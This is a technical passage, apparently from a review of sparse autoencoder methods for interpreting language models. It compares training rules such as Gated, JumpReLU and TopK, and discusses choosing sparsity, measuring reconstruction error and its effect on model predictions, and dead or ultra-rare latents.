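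γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂ · x

γ equals 1 when the reconstructions have the right length and 0.9 in the example above. In a one-layer model, γ fell further below 1 as the penalty increased. They also tried a simple repair, in which they froze the directions of a trained SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of their own method's improvement. The L1 penalty had evidently led to worse directions as well as lower strengths.

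### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

Their method, the Gated SAE, calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is:

gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag) where gate > 0, and 0 elsewhere

Only the gate carries the penalty, so nothing pushes the strengths down. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, however, so the group penalised the positive part of the gate's value and added a third term to the loss:

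L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of ReLU(gate)) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a reconstruction that uses ReLU(gate) as the strengths. This term trains the gate to open for latents that help the reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, because results got worse when the penalised gate values could also influence the decoder directions. To save parameters, W_mag and W_gate differ only by a scale factor for each latent.

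Sharing directions makes a simpler description possible. Let w be a latent's weights in W_mag, equal to ρ times its weights in W_gate, and leave out b_dec. The gate opens when w · x + ρb_gate is above zero. This happens exactly when y = w · x + b_mag is above θ = b_mag − ρb_gate. A single number and a threshold are therefore enough:

JumpReLU(y) = y if y > θ, and 0 otherwise

The five directions in a plane from the first section show the advantage of a JumpReLU over a plain ReLU. When a feature is active at strength 1, a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes the interference of 0.31 on its neighbours, but it also lowers the feature's own output to 0.69. Larger weights could bring 0.69 back to 1, but a feature at strength 2 would then come out as 2.45. The interference also doubles at strength 2, to about 0.62, so the bias no longer removes all of it. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.65 sets the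 neighbours to zero in both cases and outputs both strengths correctly.

The same Google DeepMind group turned JumpReLU into a training method of its own later in 2024. The threshold θ is hard to learn because a tiny change in it usually has no effect and occasionally switches a latent on or off. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to train with a substitute gradient with respect to θ that equals −θ/ε when y is within ε/2 of the threshold and zero otherwise. The width ε is another setting to choose.

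They follow a version from Anthropic in which the penalty for an active latent is tanh(cf), where f is its strength and its decoder direction has length 1. This penalty levels off at 1. With c = 4, lowering a strength from 2 to 1.8 reduces the penalty by about a millionth, so the penalty puts almost no pressure on the SAE to shrink it.

### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

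f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The loss is then just the squared error plus an auxiliary term for latents that have stopped firing, so no term penalizes larger strengths. Choosing k also fixes L0 from the start, whereas with a penalty you have to try several values of λ to get the L0 you want.

But TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, whether it is a comma or a word that brings together several subjects. In late 2024, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed BatchTopK, which keeps the b × k largest values across a batch of b tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, the first with latent strengths 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and the second with 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token, and 1 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

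A token's latents shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection after training. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent, whereas an SAE trained with JumpReLU from the beginning has a separate threshold for each.

### The sparsity-reconstruction curve

To compare rules, researchers train several SAEs with each rule, varying λ or k, and plot reconstruction quality against L0. A rule counts as better if its curve is higher at every L0. Researchers often measure quality by explained variance. They can also use loss recovered, the share of the language model's next-token performance that remains when reconstructions replace the activations. Replacing the activations with zeros scores 0 on this scale.

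Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream in each of five layers of Pythia 2.8B. They gave the L1 SAEs 50 percent more latents to offset the extra computation Gated SAEs need in training. At every site, the Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss with the same number of active latents, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents to recover the same amount. People who rated latents from Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B without knowing which kind of SAE each came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. The Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference too small to rule out chance.

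Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE reconstructed activations better than an L1 SAE with the same 32,768 latents, and about as well as a Gated SAE. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, TopK also disturbed the model's predictions less than the alternatives did at the same L0.

Beyond this, the order is unclear. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK in tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B were mixed when the measure was damage to the model's predictions. The ranking also changes with the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, published a set of eight tests along with more than 200 SAEs to compare. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, report results from this benchmark for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

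| Rule | L0 | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Removing a misleading cue | Removing one class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 469 | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.228 | 0.026 |
| Gated | 409 | 0.871 | 0.959 | 0.294 | 0.086 |
| JumpReLU | 305 | 0.855 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.099 |
| TopK | 334 | 0.859 | 0.958 | 0.332 | 0.213 |
| BatchTopK | 339 | 0.859 | 0.957 | 0.268 | 0.267 |

Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that sees only a few latents. The last two columns score the effect of deleting a few latents. In one test, the deletion should stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and in the other it should degrade the classifier for one class without affecting the classifiers for other classes.

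The L1 SAE has the worst reconstruction even though it uses the most latents, which fits the earlier results. The other rows are too close to rank. Gated has the highest explained variance, but it uses about 100 more latents per token than JumpReLU. The probing scores hardly differ, and a different SAE scores best on each of the two deletion tests.

### When L0 is too low

Gao and colleagues noted in passing that a better curve doesn't always mean a better SAE. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct any activation perfectly with one latent, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that the curve can also mislead with ordinary dictionaries.

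They used artificial data so that they knew the true features. Their smallest experiment had five features at right angles to each other, with two active on average, and the fifth tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the first four features each picked up some of the fifth feature's direction. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent when any of the others was present, the four latents picked up a negative amount of its direction.

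A small calculation shows why training does this. Suppose an SAE has a latent for umbrellas, but its budget is too small for a rain latent as well. Rain has strength 1 when present, and it is present on 30 percent of the tokens without umbrellas and 60 percent of the tokens with them. The decoder's constant term can supply 0.3 of the rain direction everywhere, which leaves an average squared error of 0.33 along that direction on umbrella tokens. If the umbrella latent adds another 0.3 of rain whenever it fires, the error falls to 0.24. If rain were rarer with umbrellas than without, the latent would reduce the error by subtracting some rain instead. It should leave rain out only if the two are unrelated. Researchers call this mixing "hedging", and it can also happen when the dictionary is too small.

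Features in language are usually related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two seldom occur together.

A larger experiment had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned the true features. At 18 it mixed some of them but still had many correct latents, while at 5 every latent was wrong to some extent. The SAE trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the true features but allowed to use only five at a time. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs' latents barely resembled the true features, yet they explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE given those features, so choosing between them by the curve would have meant rejecting the correct SAE.

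The correct SAE does worse only because its L0 is limited to five. At its natural L0 of 11, it reconstructs the data properly. The curve is therefore misleading only where L0 is below the true number of active features. Nobody knows that number for a real language model, so we can't tell from the curve alone which part of it to trust.

### A test for L0, tried on Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test that doesn't require knowing the true features. If each decoder direction stands for one feature, most directions should have almost nothing in common with a given activation, because most features are absent from it. If the directions are mixtures, many of them will overlap with it to some degree. The test goes as follows:

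1. Take a batch of b activations, subtract the decoder's constant term, and calculate the dot product of each with every decoder direction.
2. Sort all of these values together, from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value in position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0. About half the dictionary size worked best on language models.

A low score suggests that the latents are clean. On the 50-feature data, with SAEs trained at L0 values from 2 to 25, the score was lowest at 11, the true L0. The average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring sign, was also lowest there. JumpReLU SAEs ended up with an L0 near 11 over a wide range of penalties, even though L0 was not set directly.

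The check on real activations used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B with 500 million tokens each. In both models the score rose steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, were most accurate at around the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the two measures suggested an L0 between 200 and 250.

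Above that range the score is less informative. In the Gemma layer 5 SAEs it stayed almost flat, and its lowest point was somewhere in the flat stretch rather than at the bend where the steep rise begins. At layer 12, most decoder directions overlapped even less at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group overlapped heavily. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and still too low for others, because one threshold may not suit them all. That could be why JumpReLU, which has a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK in the probing tests at high L0.

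Most of the public SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100. If the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250, many of the SAEs that researchers have studied mix correlated features. The evidence comes from only three layers in two models, and it is indirect, since good probing accuracy doesn't prove that latents match the model's features.

Two older results are consistent with this. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found the single latent that best predicted the label in each of 61 classification datasets. As k increased, these predictions improved and then got worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the decoders of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of directions. Decoders from L1 SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better reconstructions than those trained at about 10, even when the search could use only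 ten directions. The best Gated SAE decoders came from training at an L0 of about 20 to 30. The group suggests that weakly active latents may inflate the L0 of ordinary SAEs, so L0 values may not be comparable between SAEs that enforce sparsity differently.

### Setting how often each latent fires

L0 is an average, so a single setting may not suit data in which some tokens involve far more features than others. Chen and colleagues built such a case from 128 random directions in 42 dimensions. Half of the data points combined three of the directions and the other half combined 20. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with it.

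TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the features with K = 20, 24.2 percent with K = 30 and 23.4 percent with K = 50. With a looser similarity threshold of 0.8, or about 37 degrees, K = 50 still recovered 94.5 percent, so too high a K had mostly tilted the latents away from the features rather than lost the features altogether. Chen and colleagues tried no K below 20, although the average number of active features was 11.5, so the experiment doesn't show what too low a K would do. With 64 latents for every feature, a high recovery rate also doesn't show how many of the remaining latents match nothing.

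Their own method, group bias adaptation, controls how often each latent fires across the data instead of how many fire on each token. It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, and gives each group a target frequency. In this experiment the targets ranged from 50 percent of data points down to 0.1 percent. Periodically during training, the method lowers the bias of latents that fire more often than their target and raises the bias of those that almost never fire. Gradient descent trains the other parameters on squared error alone. The idea is that a latent learns a feature most reliably when it fires about as often as the feature occurs, or somewhat more often. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for random features that occur independently of one another.

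The method recovered all 128 features under both criteria, but recovery fell to 3.9 percent under the stricter one when the highest target frequency was only 1 percent, because each feature in this data occurs on about 9 percent of data points. The range of frequencies therefore still has to be chosen well, though a wide range is easier to get right than a single K. At an L0 of 309 on Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 90.2 percent of the variance, more than any SAE in the table above, but its sparse probing score of 0.956 was slightly lower than all of theirs. It also can't easily produce very sparse SAEs. Attempts to get below an L0 of about 130 left more than half of the latents inactive.

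### Choosing L0 in practice

No formula gives the right L0 for a layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the most concrete advice. They recommend training SAEs at a range of L0 values, calculating the decoder score for each, and choosing the L0 just above the point where the score starts to climb steeply. This requires training many SAEs to get one. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

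It seems safer to set L0 too high than too low, at least early in training. When L0 started at 20 on the 50-feature data and was gradually lowered to the correct 11, the SAE still learned the true features. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents remained wrong. Other researchers let L0 vary by token. One such method, AdaptiveK, predicts how complex an input is and sets L0 accordingly, though Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this doesn't by itself show that the latents are meaningful.

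Even with a well-chosen L0, an SAE may not fully recover the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that an idealised SAE generally fails to do so unless those features are extremely sparse.

Users of a released collection can choose only among the sparsity levels that its makers trained, and raising L0 makes the latents less interpretable. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that simple descriptions based on token patterns fitted latents less well as k increased. The frequency-weighted scores from Smith and colleagues are consistent with this. If an L0 of around 200 brings the latents closer to the model's own features, the more accurate latents may also be harder to describe.

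## What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction misses something however well researchers choose L0, and squared error doesn't show whether the missing part affects the language model's predictions. Researchers test this by replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much worse it predicts text.

### The substitution test

The test runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation at every token with its reconstruction, and then runs the later layers. The usual measure is the next-token loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.1, that probability has typically fallen by about 10 percent.

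Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports, for each of its twelve SAEs, GPT-2 small's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Without replacement, the loss is about 3.3.

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Latents that fire | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 15 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
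| 2 | 98.07% | 19 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 26 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 44 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 54 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

At layer 11, the loss is about 0.27 higher than normal, so the probability of the correct token is typically 24 percent lower. Overall, explained variance falls and the loss rises with depth, but the two are only loosely related. From layer 3 to layer 9, explained variance drops by almost five points while the loss improves slightly. Layer 11 has higher explained variance than layer 10 but a worse loss.

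The layers aren't strictly comparable, because Bloom gave the sparsity penalty the same weight in all of them, while activation norms grow with depth. Squared error grows with the square of the norm and the L1 penalty only in proportion to it, so the penalty pushed the later SAEs less strongly toward sparsity.

### Why loss recovered is usually high

A loss of 3.57 means little to someone who doesn't know the model. Many papers therefore convert it into loss recovered:

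loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, which makes L_zero very large. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes SAEs with 131,072 latents for GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Inserting one of these SAEs raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeroing the residual stream raised it to more than 10. If we take L_zero to be 10, the score is 6.94 / 7.12, or about 97.5 percent. Yet most of the latents never fired, and the team didn't consider the SAE particularly good. The result comes from a set of short write-ups that, according to Google DeepMind's summary, "didn't yet meet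 our bar for a paper".

On the same scale, an SAE that raised the loss to 3.59 would still score 90 percent, even though it would roughly halve the typical probability of the correct token. If zeroing also gave a loss of 10 in GPT-2 small, the worst layer in the table above would score 96 percent.

Gao and colleagues suggest estimating how much computing power it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss by the usual formula. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. This comparison is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of computing power.

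### When one direction dominates explained variance

Explained variance can be just as flattering. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction, the first principal component, often accounts for nearly all of the variance. The cause is a few extremely large values at certain tokens. If w is this direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share U splits into two parts:

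U = w × U_first + (1 − w) × U_rest

In GPT-2, 97 percent of the variance lies along one main direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. They miss about 14 percent of the remaining variance, but this is only 0.4 percent of the total (0.03 × 0.14), so the reported explained variance is 99.6 percent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the reported figure is 99.96 percent, although the SAEs miss 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

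Delisle and Tan address this by subtracting the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44 percent. The error outside the main direction fell by 34 percent in Qwen but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. The problem is milder in some released SAEs, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported share.

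### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Even an accurate measure of the error's size doesn't show how much the error matters. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Wes Gurnee, 2024) compared reconstructions with random vectors equally far from the true activation. If SAEs left out only unimportant details, their errors should have done no more harm than the random ones.

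Gurnee measured harm mainly by the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement:

KL = sum over all tokens of p ln(p / q)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and that inserting the SAE swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the original and new distributions is 0.42. Gurnee prefers KL divergence to loss recovered for this reason. One commenter on Gurnee's post was less sure, since shifts among wrong tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining.

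On two million tokens, Bloom's reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random vectors, depending on the layer. The loss also rose two to four times as much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Scaling the original activations down to the length of the reconstructions did almost no harm, so shrinkage doesn't explain why Bloom's reconstructions did worse than the random vectors. Errors building up across a passage don't fully explain it either, because when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the KL divergence there was still more than twice that of the random vectors.

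A reply to the post offered a reading of these results that was more favourable to SAEs. If an SAE finds the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, all of its error lies along directions that later layers use. A random error is spread over hundreds of directions and may not disturb any of them enough to matter. Gurnee objected that this should make every reconstruction unusually harmful. In the post's comparison of individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random vector, and others were much more harmful.

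Gurnee had also suggested that the random vectors might be a poor comparison. If a model uses only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, half of a random error's squared length falls in dimensions where it has no effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with random errors that vary in the same way as real activations. In one version, they drew two random vectors from a distribution with the mean and covariance of the activations and used their difference as the error's direction. In another, they used the difference between two real activations.

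Both kinds of error did roughly as much harm as the SAE's, and at layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably, which Lee and Heimersheim don't explain. An earlier baseline, from Heimersheim and Jake Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved the original activation towards another one. This does extra harm because it partly subtracts the original activation, and according to a later note on that post, Heimersheim is less confident in its results.

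Gurnee's gap thus seems to come mostly from comparing SAE errors with errors in directions the model hardly uses. The SAE errors are still just as damaging, but a typical change of the same size along directions in which activations vary would do about as much damage.

### Larger dictionaries and the error that remains

More latents should mean a smaller error, and Gao and colleagues measured how much smaller. For GPT-4, the following formula fitted the error of SAEs with M latents, k of them active per token:

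error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An SAE that always output the mean activation would have an error of 1. The first term of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on the number of latents, M, so adding latents can't reduce the error below it.

With k = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. The floor is 0.20, so two thirds of the larger SAE's error would remain however large the dictionary became. With k = 128, the two errors are 0.34 and 0.23, and the floor falls only to 0.18. The group inferred this floor from the bend in the curve rather than observing it directly, and only for values of k much smaller than the activation's dimension.

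At the same k, a smaller language model needed fewer latents to reach a given error. In GPT-2 small, when L0 was fixed and only the dictionary size varied, squared error closely tracked the damage to the model's predictions. Reconstruction error is therefore a better guide to that damage within such a series than across the layers in Bloom's table. Larger dictionaries also take longer to train. For GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as M^0.6, where M is the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary required about 1.5 times as much text.

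Gao and colleagues were surprised to find a floor at all, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary could capture efficiently. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself, using released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

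x − x̂ ≈ Bx

A linear map fitted on 150,000 activations to predict the SAE's reconstruction error was tested on another 97,000. It explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in that length.

A missing latent would produce this kind of predictable error. If the dictionary lacks a latent for a feature with direction d, the error contains d multiplied by the feature's strength, and the dot product d · x gives that strength if other features barely overlap with d. Shrinkage alone doesn't seem to explain the predictable part. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, but if that were the explanation, Bx would point in nearly the same direction as x, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

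In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that B can't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a given L0, while the predictable part shrank. The unpredictable part fell when L0 increased. In other layers, it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, though too few SAEs were available to be sure. If the middle-layer pattern continues in larger dictionaries, adding latents will reduce only part of the error.

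Engels and colleagues found other signs that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features. They trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were about five points less interpretable. These differences are small. When they added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the unpredictable error isn't harmless noise.

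They also tried to reduce the unpredictable part. Replacing the encoder with a slower search algorithm, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues had done, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly affected this part. Reconstructions of earlier components, such as the preceding MLP and attention outputs, predicted 4 to 14 percent of it. This could help researchers shrink the error nodes when they trace circuits.

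Later work hasn't settled where the floor comes from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that approximating a curved feature more closely may take more and more latents, but this alone doesn't imply an error that never goes away. The survey also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for quantities with different denominators, including shares of variance, of paths through a circuit and of prompts, so the percentages aren't interchangeable.

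Some of the error may arise because one dictionary has to cover many domains. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs specialised in a single domain with Gemma Scope's general ones, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The specialised SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every L0 and recovered more of the loss.

### Training on the model's predictions

An SAE trained on squared error may use many of its latents for variation that has little effect on what the model predicts. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore replaced the squared error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE:

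L = KL + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The language model's own weights stay fixed. One risk is that the SAE will learn to produce the right predictions by an unusual route through the later layers. In a second version, the group added a penalty for differences between the later layers' activations and their normal values. They trained all three types on GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents each, and compared three SAEs for layer 6 that did similar damage:

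| Training target | L0 | Latents that fire | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both new types raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as the ordinary SAE did. Their automated interpretability scores were no worse when the penalty on later activations was included. Giving the ordinary SAE more latents or twice as much data didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

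However, training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and the SAE trained on predictions alone reconstructed activations much worse at every later layer. This suggests the model was reaching similar predictions by a different route. Penalizing errors in later activations largely fixed this and also made separate training runs agree better.

Better predictions also don't mean each latent has more influence on the output. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of latents that weren't active at the time. Among SAEs with similar L0, the latents trained only on predictions changed the output least. They suspect these latents' directions are spread more evenly over the space, though they doubt that comparing SAEs at equal L0 is fair.

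Most of the benefit may be available more cheaply. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error in the usual way and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

The factor α changes with every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this short final stage of training reduced the extra loss by 20 to 50 percent. It usually matched or beat training on predictions throughout, in about half the time, but did worse on Gemma when only 20 latents could be active.

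Ordinary SAEs take less compute to train than SAEs trained on the model's predictions, because researchers can store activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for many SAEs without running the model's later layers. Training on predictions requires running the whole model and passing gradients back through it.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and instead makes small changes to the language model's weights so that it works better with the reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, this worked nearly as well as Karvonen's method when the changes covered all layers, but researchers are then interpreting a slightly different model. Combining the fixes worked little better than the best one alone. A correction with only two directions per adjusted matrix captured more than half of the gain. Karvonen concludes that the methods all correct the same simple error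 in SAEs trained on activations.

Fixing that error doesn't reliably produce better latents. On SAEBench, the short final training stage improved some scores for ReLU SAEs, including sparse probing, but made them worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier.

Transcoders also change the target, learning to predict an MLP's output rather than reconstruct its input. Their latents therefore describe what the MLP does, which makes transcoders well suited to tracing computations. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and the part of the output it fails to predict remains unexplained.

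### Replacing several layers at once

Explaining a whole model would require SAEs at many layers, and their errors can interact. When one SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's original activations, the next SAE receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by training each later SAE only on the difference between its layer's activations and a linear prediction of them from the previous chosen layer. They tested the method on four layers of Pythia 1.4B and several sets of layers in Gemma 2 9B.

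On Pythia, these SAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. They still did less damage to the model's predictions when every SAE received the original activation. When each SAE instead received the output of the earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better at very low k, and the new ones did better at k = 160 and 320. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its reconstruction at a late layer also uses the latents active at earlier layers.

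Reconstruction quality is also only weakly related to how latents behave in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma 3 1B. For three behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, it measured how often the latents' separate effects predicted the wrong direction for their combined effect. The correlation between this error rate and the unexplained variance was between −0.11 and −0.01, so prompts with better reconstructions didn't have more predictable combined effects.

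## Latents that never fire and latents that fire on most tokens

In many SAEs, some latents never fire, so the dictionary's size is only an upper limit on how many latents the SAE uses. Researchers call these latents dead. A few other latents fire on so many tokens that they are hardly sparse. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

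Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Let y = w · x + b be a latent's pre-activation, the value that goes into the ReLU. When y is negative, the latent's strength is zero and stays zero if w or b changes slightly, so the gradients for w and b are zero. The gradient for the decoder direction is proportional to the latent's strength, so it is zero too. If this happens on every token, training cannot directly change the latent. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive pre-activation gets stuck in the same way if it is never among the k largest.

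A dead latent can therefore revive only when something else changes. Many SAEs subtract a bias vector, shared by all latents, from the activation before encoding it. Training keeps adjusting this vector, and a shift can raise a dead latent's pre-activation above zero. In a TopK SAE, a dead latent may also revive because the competing latents become weaker.

Dead latents waste computation because the encoder still calculates a value for each one. They also leave fewer directions for reconstructing the activations, and Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction became substantially worse as a result. The researchers mention an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

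Every count of dead latents depends on a cutoff, because no finite sample can prove that a latent never fires. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens, while other groups test on as few as 100,000. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 90 percent chance of being counted as dead in the smaller sample.

### Reading a histogram of firing frequencies

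Researchers calculate the share of tokens on which each latent fires and plot a histogram of the base-10 logarithms. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 appears at −4. The frequencies add up to L0, so their average is L0 divided by the number of latents. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, the average is 0.4 percent, or −2.4 on this scale. Dead latents have a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so they usually appear as a separate spike at the left edge. Dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, are to the right of −1.

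The histogram for Gao and colleagues' SAEs had one roughly bell-shaped hump. Bricken and colleagues had found a second hump far to the left, made up of latents that fired extremely rarely. The difference may arise because Gao and colleagues gave an extra training signal to any latent that had not fired for 10 million tokens, which makes frequencies much below one in 10 million unlikely to last.

### Early cases and the ultra-rare cluster

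Cunningham and colleagues report that in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, trained on one of Pythia's MLP layers, fewer than half the latents might be active enough for automated interpretation, which would leave fewer usable latents than neurons. To be interpreted, a latent had to respond in just 20 of 50,000 text fragments. In the early layers, however, most latents were active.

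Soon afterwards, Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) described an SAE with 16,384 latents for the one-layer GELU model. The SAE had no truly dead latents, but about 60 percent fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a separate peak in the distribution of firing frequencies. These latents seemed uninterpretable, and removing them lowered the loss recovered only from 92 to 91 percent.

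Almost all of these latents had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5 percent having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95 percent of the group fired at once. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. When Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random seed, a similar cluster appeared, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. This was surprising because rarely firing latents usually differ between training runs. Nanda took this as a hint that the direction was a property of the language model and not just an accident of training the SAE.

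Nobody has worked out what the direction means. Nanda looked at the texts that activated it most, its neurons and its effect on the next token, and found no clear pattern. The direction was also unrelated to the average activation. Nanda then trained a new SAE with its weights forced to stay at right angles to the direction, but another cluster of ultra-rare latents formed along a different direction.

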